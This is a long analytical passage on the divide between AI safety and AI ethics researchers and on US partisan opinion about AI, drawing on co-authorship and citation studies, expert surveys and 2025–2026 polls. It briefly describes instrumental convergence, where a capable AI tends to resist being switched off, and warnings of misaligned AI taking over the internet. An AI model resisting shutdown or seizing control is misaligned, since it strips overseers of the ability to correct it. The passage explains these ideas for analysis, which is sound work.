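Others on the left have moved the opposite way. Common Dreams published an essay by a veteran campaigner against war and racism who used to regard AI as a secondary issue and now calls the race to build it the most urgent threat humanity faces. The campaigner argues that AI speeds up the older problems by giving states better surveillance and corporations more power over workers. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that even people who dislike AI should not ignore it, and describes Sanders as an exception within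 his own party. Catherine Bracy, who runs the campaign group TechEquity, thinks such criticism is only partly fair. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy points to the coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that TechEquity leads in California, whose agenda assumes that AI will profoundly affect society and the economy. A campaign focused on ethics can evidently take powerful AI seriously without accepting forecasts of extinction.

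Safety advocates have taken up more of their critics' language. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 134,000 people have signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The requirement for public support resembles the question that Lazar and colleagues asked in 2023 about a democratic majority. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns about unaccountable institutions gaining power as machines replace people, much as Gebru and her co-authors did in their reply to the pause letter. Hanna was unimpressed and brought up the phrase "pro-human" on the podcast as a joke. Critics who distrust the speaker can easily take borrowed language as marketing.

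Some in the safety movement now regret raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that the campaign group PauseAI condemned, suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of doing so. ControlAI, another campaign group, has begun paying popular video makers to reach the public, and one of the videos it paid for got 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

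But a broad coalition would bring in unions worried about jobs, environmentalists fighting data centres and conservatives alarmed by AI companions, most of whom would not be joining to prevent extinction. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, reports that the safety community is split over whether these other concerns could distract from the biggest risks. Critics of the safety community argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and safety advocates who worry about a broad coalition are making the same argument in reverse.

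## What publication records show about the split between researchers

A few well-known people argued in public over the open letters. Most researchers in AI safety and AI ethics never joined in, but they published papers, and two pairs of researchers have used those papers to measure how far apart the fields are. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether papers in one field discuss the other.

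Neither pair measured hostility. Researchers who never cite or co-write with people in a neighbouring field may have nothing against them, and citing people doesn't mean being on good terms with them, as the pause letter's reference list showed.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences were on artificial intelligence and machine learning, five were on language processing, and three were on ethics or on secure and trustworthy systems. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

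They labelled each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. Papers counted as pure only if they scored exactly 1 (safety) or 0 (ethics), and all but 609 did. They scored authors the same way, pooling each person's papers. About half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers counted as mixed, because a single keyword from the other list was enough.

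A small invented network shows what they then measured. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal work on safety and have all written papers with one another, and Dee, Eli and Fay have done the same in ethics. Cal and Dee have also written a paper together. Six of the seven co-author links join people in the same field, so the network's homophily, the share of links within a field, is 86 per cent. The shortest path between two people is the route with the fewest links, so the shortest path from Ana to Fay has three links and runs through Cal and Dee. There are nine ways to pair a safety researcher with an ethics researcher, and the shortest path for every pair includes both Cal and Dee.

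The real network's homophily is 83.1 per cent, higher than the figure for safety researchers (73.5 per cent) or ethics researchers (68.2 per cent) alone, because a link between the fields counts in both fields' figures but only once in the total. These percentages imply that for every 100 links between two safety researchers, there are about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the fields, so 177 of 213 links stay within a field. Only about half would stay within a field if the same people had the same number of links but chose their co-authors without regard to field.

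That arithmetic has no category for links to mixed authors, who are half the network. It cannot describe only the pure authors either, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together. Their paper would have to match at least one keyword but none from either list. The calculation therefore seems to have counted mixed authors on whichever side their keywords leaned. The 83.1 per cent is probably the share of links between people who lean the same way, which is a weaker finding than two separate communities.

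Some of the homophily also comes from the method. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship in computer science, measured homophily by race and gender against what random mixing would produce, allowing for how many co-authors each person had. It found strong homophily among White, East Asian and Indian researchers. Unlike race, a person's field in Roytburg and Miller's study depends on which papers they write. Two people who write a paper together on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) both acquire safety keywords from it. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against networks with shuffled labels or rewired links, and the real network was clearly more divided. But neither check removes this effect, because both break the connection between a paper and its authors' labels. A better comparison would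 be with another pair of neighbouring topics, such as translation and speech recognition, whose researchers presumably also write mostly with others in their own field.

The labels describe topics, and the topics match the camps only loosely. Robustness, human feedback and jailbreaking are safety keywords, while hate speech, copyright and data privacy are ethics keywords. Researchers can build better hate-speech filters without objecting to talk of extinction, or test jailbreaks without fearing extinction. The keywords were also imprecise, with false-positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics in a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers. The language model later removed most of the irrelevant papers, but keyword counts still determined each researcher's field.

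The split could disappear under a different definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to the field. They point out that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were narrower. Under the simple view, most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as ethics would count as safety papers.

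### How much depends on a few authors

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile. According to their abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the bridging links, but the detailed results cover authors rather than papers. In those results, 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers run through the 1 per cent of authors with the most links, about 46 people.

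To test whether that is unusual, they compared the real network with two artificial ones. In the first, they kept every link but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the second, they kept each author's number of links but changed which authors were linked.

| Share of safety–ethics shortest paths carried by | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
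| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removal of the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the labels lowers the top 1 per cent's share by only about five percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the concentration would remain even if the fields were random groups of people. In the toy network, too, Cal and Dee still lie on about 87 per cent of the shortest paths between fields, on average, when the labels are assigned at random, because they connect the two triangles regardless of what anyone works on. In a real network, Cal might be a professor who has thirty former students and connects safety researchers to one another as well as to ethics researchers.

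Roytburg and Miller's figures do not support their claim that connectivity collapses much faster in the real network than in the artificial ones when they remove the best-connected authors. Over the first 200 removals, the top 5 per cent's share of the remaining paths fell by 37 points in the real network, 39 in the shuffled one and 59 in the rewired one. After 100 removals, the top 1 per cent's share was zero in all three. Because these are shares of the remaining paths, they also don't show how many safety and ethics researchers lost contact altogether.

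The distance between researchers in the co-authorship network is better evidence of a divide. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5 per cent when field labels are assigned at random. But ethics researchers are even less connected to each other, at 15.0 per cent of pairs within five steps, compared with 23.6 per cent for safety researchers. Within seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs is only one percentage point and no longer significant. The records show a moderate separation in who works with whom, much of which may be due to people working on different topics.

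### Whether papers discuss the other field

Co-authorship data do not show what the papers contain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers for the current version of their study, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety. The ethics papers come from FAccT and the AI, Ethics, and Society conference. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they took the safety papers from an earlier review and from the publications of 35 labs and some individual researchers.

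A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores below 3 as low and defined their four modes by the four combinations of high and low scores.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Number of papers |
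|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | about 3,370 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of papers disengage. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal, but their scoring instructions cover only whether a paper discusses the other field. A paper on making image classifiers less sensitive to noise gets the lowest score for engagement if it never mentions AI ethics, even though its authors may have had no reason to.

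Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. This fits Häggström's impression that the hostility is lopsided, but the confrontational papers number only about 26 in ethics and six in safety. Even among ethics papers that mention AI safety, only 5.5 per cent confront it. A safety researcher who thinks the ethics field as a whole is hostile to safety is generalising from very few publications, although some of them, such as the TESCREAL paper by Gebru and Torres, are widely read.

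A paper counts as "radical confrontation", whatever its tone, if it discusses the other field's positions at length without combining the two fields' concerns. One of the examples is the ordinary academic objection that fears of losing control of AI assume the systems work, when many deployed systems don't. Genre could also explain part of the difference between the fields. Ethics conferences publish critical essays, whereas a safety researcher with a complaint about AI ethics is more likely to put it in a blog post, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blogs.

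The scores are uncertain. To check the language model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rarer modes and 100 that it had put in disengagement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons where they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are less independent because the researchers had seen the model's reasoning.

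The study checked only a small sample of the papers that the model classed as disengaged. If the model was wrong about 3 per cent of all the papers in that category, it missed about 100 that belong in the other modes, compared with the 163 it found. Engagement would still be rare with an error of that size, but the exact ratio between the fields might change.

### Where the fields meet

The two fields meet most directly over value alignment. About 31 per cent of both bridging and confronting papers deal with moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. For reward modelling, which means training a system on a learned estimate of what people prefer, the figures are 25 per cent of bridging papers, 38 per cent of confronting papers and 10 per cent of disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question, for example using reward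 modelling to study whose values a chatbot should follow. Confronting papers often express doubt that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target.

A fifth of the disengaged papers cover methods for technical robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confronting papers do. Fairness seems to follow a similar pattern. Papers that engage with the other field are more likely than the rest to name discrimination as a risk but less likely to cover techniques for reducing it, although each difference on its own is too small to be statistically reliable. The exchange between the fields is mostly about values and governance, and little of it is about engineering.

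Even these papers rarely reject a specific concern outright. A language model recorded the position each of the 163 papers took on the risks and remedies central to it. Of its 1,254 judgements, about 71 per cent recorded endorsement, 26 per cent recorded qualified support, and only 1.4 per cent recorded that a paper contested the risk or remedy. Nobody checked these judgements independently. If they are roughly right, the published dispute is more about how to describe particular dangers and which to put first than about whether they exist.

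### The case for sharing problems

Roytburg and Miller propose bringing the researchers together through joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together and use reviewers from both fields. They also suggest shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend a narrower goal, working on shared problems, which they distinguish from connecting communities and reconciling worldviews. Two people can study the same faulty test without agreeing about longtermism or whether superintelligence is coming. Working together would also save effort, because researchers in one field sometimes unknowingly reinvent ideas from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect new communities to grow out of the shared work. They set the other two goals aside partly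 because studying them would need sociologists and anthropologists, so their preference does not rest on evidence that those goals are out of reach.

They think the largest opportunity is to work out what evaluations of AI systems can prove. Researchers in both fields already make similar complaints. One ethics paper points out that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. A safety paper warns that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation.

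Conflicting safeguards are another shared problem. Some methods for making language models less toxic have biased them against marginalised groups, so one researcher may count a measure as a success while another sees it as a new harm. A safety team and an ethics team could test for both toxicity and bias in one experiment, without issuing a joint statement about which matters more.

Interest in public oversight is uneven. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side discuss how outsiders could gain the knowledge and legal power to oversee AI, for example through audits, but only one of the 21 bridging papers from the ethics side does. Seven of the 26 confronting papers from the ethics side discuss it. Some of the ethics researchers who could contribute most on audits may be the least inclined to work with safety researchers.

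The proposal may not reduce conflict, because value alignment is already a shared problem and attracts confrontation about as readily as bridging. The study compares papers but doesn't follow researchers over time, so it cannot show whether working on a shared problem makes them more trusting or more willing to collaborate again. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also concede that bridging might sometimes dilute AI governance, in which case confrontation or separate work could be more useful.

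### Fieldwork on the communities

Publication records miss much of what holds a research community together. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats the safety side as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. It describes a typical path into the field, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on web forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. By then the community has shaped the student's career, though the student may not have written a conference paper.

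The study covers the safety community and deliberately excludes parallel communities such as AI ethics. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, similar research on AI ethics is largely lacking. It is therefore hard to tell whether safety researchers are unusually inward-looking or whether ethics researchers are just as closely tied together by their own clubs, funders and reading lists.

Interviews suggest that the safety community is less uniform than it looks. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what the community should do about it. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. An ethics critic looking for collaborators would find some safety researchers much closer to their own position than others.

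### Hostility on social media

The insults are mostly in places that neither bibliometric study covers. Bristow and colleagues gathered examples from articles, interviews and social media. Some ethics critics called the fear of extinction a fetish or a pseudo-religion, while people on the safety side dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues" or gloated about the press attention their own ideas were getting. These examples show that the hostility exists but not how common it is, because nobody collects polite remarks for comparison.

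Measuring how common hostility is requires a sample that includes polite remarks. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected every post from 25 Reddit forums between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, and used a language model to label about 336,000 of them. They counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion, so strong criticism of AI did not count unless it became insulting. The model also labelled the target of each toxic post.

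In polarised forums, those devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0 per cent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 per cent in general AI forums. In the pro-AI forums, 67.2 per cent of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, and in the anti-AI forums 46.5 per cent attacked people who support it. Most of the abuse in the general forums targeted AI systems and companies. The toxic share in the polarised forums rose from 24.3 per cent in 2023 to 30.3 per cent in 2024 and then stayed fairly stable, even when controversies such as the one over AI images in the style of Studio Ghibli brought many new posts.

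In a test against human judgement, about a quarter of the posts that the model labelled toxic were not, and it missed about a fifth of those that were. These errors are too small to explain the gap between 30 per cent and 4 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues compared supporters and opponents of AI, many of whom were arguing about AI art. They did not separate safety advocates from ethics critics, and their anti-AI group combines a forum called AIDangers with ones called ArtistHate and aislop. The percentages therefore don't show how the two groups of researchers treat each other.

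Rudeness is only one form of hostility. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) analysed 2.86 million posts about the 2024 US presidential election from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X. It distinguished six elements of hostile language: drawing a boundary between groups, presenting the other group as a threat, scapegoating it, judging it negatively, dehumanising it and calling for action against it. An essay warning that a rival field is a front for eugenics or corporate interests could contain several of these elements without a rude word, so a toxicity detector might not flag it.

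Neither of these studies sampled safety and ethics researchers, but a researcher could combine their methods. Roytburg and Miller have released their data, which would provide a list of authors in each field. The researcher could then collect those authors' public posts, including those that never mention the other field, and label each post's tone and target. Repeating this each year would show whether hostility is rising, whether it comes mainly from one side, and whether a few dozen accounts produce most of it.

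## What opinion surveys show about experts and the public

Most AI researchers have never published anything about catastrophic risk, so surveys are a better guide than papers to what they think of it. Pollsters have also questioned the American public about AI many times since 2021, and Democrats and Republicans have begun to answer differently.

### What AI researchers believe and what they have read

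In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated how well they knew eight technical concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They also said how far they agreed with nine statements, which Field based on objections AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

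In Field's survey, about 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought safety work often wastes time and slows progress. But 43 per cent thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 42 per cent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The survey predates AI's mathematical proofs of 2026, so the 42 per cent figure in particular is probably out of date.

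Many respondents did not know the safety literature. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that a capable system will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal, and it is central to the argument that AI might resist human control. The abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Fifty-eight per cent had never heard of scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, or knew only the name.

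Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI-safety research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. However, only about 26 people knew the concept well, and about a third of them may be safety researchers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was weakly correlated (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

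A small experiment within the survey gives the unfamiliarity theory little support. Each participant read one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that avoided AGI and existential risk. Opinions barely changed, even among those who read an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook. But five minutes of reading is a weak test, and each group had only about 22 of the 87 people who reached the final part of the survey.

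The sample is also a poor guide to the whole profession. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

### Two camps or a spread

Field describes two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the economic stakes of an AI catastrophe, cites this result as evidence of "two polarized camps" among experts, but the survey does not show that.

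Field found that people who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think the risks were overstated and to trust that AI could be switched off. The same correlations would appear if researchers were spread evenly from very sceptical to very worried, so they do not show that researchers fall into two separate groups.

The averages don't show whether respondents form two camps either. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the mean answer was 3.13 for "risks are overstated" and 3.06 for "future AIs will be tools". The standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from the mean, were 1.19 and 1.07. The standard deviation would be 1 if half the respondents had answered 2 and half 4, and about 1.4 if answers had been spread evenly over all five options. The actual figures lie between these, so they are consistent with two moderate camps or a continuous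 spread, but not with a profession divided between the two extremes, which would give a standard deviation of 2.

Field's supposed worldviews overlap. Of those surveyed, 43 per cent agreed that the risks are overstated, which is part of the "tool" view, and 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, which is part of the "agent" view. At least 20 per cent must therefore have agreed with both. A researcher can easily do so by thinking that the danger is real but that the loudest warnings exaggerate it.

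Expert opinion therefore looks more like a spread than two camps, with a small group of safety researchers near one end. Their average for "risks are overstated" was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The impression of two camps comes partly from the p(doom) estimates that journalists and researchers like to quote, which run from about zero for Yann LeCun to almost 100 per cent for Yudkowsky. Both men are famous partly for holding those positions. In a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, according to Field, roughly 40 per cent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. That threshold would separate two researchers who answered 8 and 12 per cent, even though they hardly disagree.

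Responses to Field's statements don't show which camp in the wider dispute a respondent belongs to, because none of the statements concerns bias, labour or corporate power. Someone who calls catastrophic risk overstated might be an ethics critic, a normal-technology sceptic or an accelerationist. A few respondents raised concerns of this kind in the comment box. One wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another named slow damage to society such as rising inequality.

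### Party differences before September 2026

*Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (Pew Research Center, 2026) contains the longest series on American opinion about AI. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

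| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that the parties were level in June 2025. A year later the gap had reopened at half its original size, with Democrats now more concerned than Republicans. Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

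In April 2025 Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that majorities of both parties believed AI would threaten the future of humanity (60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans) and supported strict regulation (66 and 54 per cent). They concluded that the parties agreed on regulation, because party made no significant difference after they controlled for ideology, age, education and other characteristics. But ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that controlling for one removes much of the difference made by the other. The parties still differed by 12 points in their support for regulation, a modest gap by American standards.

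The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 65 per cent of Americans in a University of Pennsylvania survey in early 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among Democrats the figure was 77 per cent, and among Republicans it was 53 per cent. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* caused a similar confusion by reporting that the partisan gap had shrunk to almost nothing.

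Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies had been diverging too. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score in the annual Axios Harris poll was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also scored higher among Republicans. Anthropic, in the poll for the first time, had a gap of only one point. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic may have lost some of the Republican goodwill that its competitors enjoyed because of that dispute, but a single year's score cannot show this.

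Which party looked more worried about AI still depended on the question. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported a poll from around the start of March 2026 in which 52 per cent of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, the safety advocates' main fear. The figure was 58 per cent among Republicans and 61 per cent among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Yet Republicans liked AI better overall than Democrats did. The following month, in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 53 per cent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

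### The events of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In the resignation statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Coxon said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon added that this was "not a marketing stunt", responding to an accusation ethics critics had been making since 2023. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger thought the risk from existing models was low but worried about superintelligence produced by self-improving systems.

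Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm that could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment. His plan was for leading companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, for the US government to let companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law, and for democratic governments to seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Financial Express's *'We must slow the pace'* reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the call.

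On 14 September, President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, reported that Trump blamed the Democrats for the backlash against AI, in a week when polling put Republican opposition to data centres at 47 per cent.

Conservative commentators repeated the message. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) praised the "hoax" remark as leadership, compared the alarm to the Salem witch trials, and suggested that Musk wanted a slowdown to hold back competitors. But Republicans also heard from Steve Bannon, who appeared with Bernie Sanders at an event in Washington that same week to demand limits on AI. Trump later met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

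### The polls that followed

Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the results by how people voted in 2024. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 58 per cent supported a pause in AI development to reduce the risks, compared with 44 per cent of Trump's. Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, as 40 per cent wanted development to continue. Public First began interviewing before Trump made the "hoax" remark and finished the day after it, so the poll provides little evidence about the remark's effect.

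YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. People who expected AI to take jobs tended to be pessimistic about its other effects. Views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship".

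A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found a clearer party difference. About three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most people in both parties still thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

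In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap between the parties was wider on whether AI carried a high risk of increasing economic inequality (66 and 36 per cent) and slightly narrower on whether people might lose the ability to make decisions without it (68 and 55 per cent).

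### Whether the gap has widened

In a loose comparison with older results, the parties seem to be separating quickly. A YouGov poll covered in WIOD's *Poll: Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) found that 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. On a similar question, the Massachusetts survey put Democrats seven points ahead in 2025, and the ABC poll put them 16 points ahead in October 2026.

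But the first poll asked whether AI could ever be a threat, the second whether it will be, and the third whether the risk of extinction is high. The size of a party gap depends heavily on such choices, as the answers to a single question in the Politico poll show. Among both Harris and Trump voters, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so there is no gap on that answer. Adding those who saw a significant risk gives 43 per cent of Harris voters and 34 per cent of Trump voters, a gap of nine points. Adding those who saw a moderate risk as well gives 72 and 61 per cent, a gap of 11 points.

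The Townhall columnist made a worse comparison, inferring a "sea change" in under a year from a December 2025 poll about data centres and the September poll about the destruction of humanity. The belief about humanity's destruction was already common in April 2025, when 56 per cent of the Massachusetts sample held it.

Only questions repeated with the same wording can show whether the partisan gap has grown. The table subtracts the Republican percentage from the Democratic one, so a minus sign means a larger share of Republicans gave the answer. The first two rows come from Pew Research Center, the next two from its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, and the last two from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026).

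| Answer | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | −9 (2024) | +7 (June 2026) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | −12 (2024) | +7 (2026) |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | −1 (2024) | +12 (February 2026) |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | −16 (2024) | +13 (February 2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +24 (February–March 2026) | +22 (June–July 2026) |
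| Opposed to new data centres in their area | +18 (February–March 2026) | +15 (June–July 2026) |

Since 2024, Democrats have gone from being less worried about AI than Republicans to being more worried. The gaps on general concern and jobs have reversed and are smaller than they were, while the gap over companies is new. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* is consistent with this shift. It reports that worry about AI rose by seven points among all voters in the two years to December 2025 and by ten among Democrats, which implies a smaller rise among Republicans.

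The question about the government is harder to interpret because Pew was asking about Joe Biden's administration in 2024 and Trump's in 2026, and answers partly reflect people's views of who is in charge as well as their views of AI. Anderson and Bishop reported a related pattern from March 2025, when 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36 per cent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33 per cent trusted the European Union and 54 per cent trusted the United States.

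Annenberg interviewed nearly all the same people twice over the first half of 2026 and found no growth in the gap between Democrats and Republicans over AI regulation. Demand for more regulation rose slightly in both parties. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. However, each round included only about 650 Democrats and 500 Republicans, so the survey could easily have missed a change of several points in the gap over regulation.

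Every question in the table was last asked before September, so the results cannot show whether Coxon, Amodei and Trump pushed the parties further apart. The national figures give no sign of a sudden change in public opinion. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two thirds of Americans said in February that AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC figure after the events was 64 per cent, though the two polls worded the question differently.

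### How party leaders could have produced the gap

Most people have no settled view on how fast AI should develop. A voter who trusts Trump and hears him call the danger of AI a hoax learns which position goes with being a Republican, and may adopt it without considering the arguments. A Democrat who hears the same remark may move the other way. Political scientists call such signals "elite cues" and have used them to explain the partisan split over climate change.

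The timing fits this account. Republican concern fell and Democratic concern rose as Trump returned to office and made rapid AI development a national goal. The people who moved were liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who tend to follow politics closely and would hear their leaders' positions first. But voters had not yet fully divided along party lines. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Penn, said of the spring Annenberg survey that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do". About a quarter of respondents thought Harris and Trump would have done roughly the same job on AI, compared with 7 per cent for immigration.

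Even by September, neither party was the clear choice of voters worried about AI. In Fox's April poll, 51 per cent thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent the Republicans. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a September poll by The New York Times and Siena. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party.

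Several other explanations fit the same figures, including concern about competition with China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarised Politico's finding that many Americans, and Trump voters in particular, recognise serious risks from AI but also want to keep a lead over other countries. Wanting to keep that lead would explain why Trump voters in that poll were much less keen on a pause than Harris voters, even though they were no less likely to think destruction almost certain. It would not explain why Trump voters care more about China, a concern they could have learned from party leaders.

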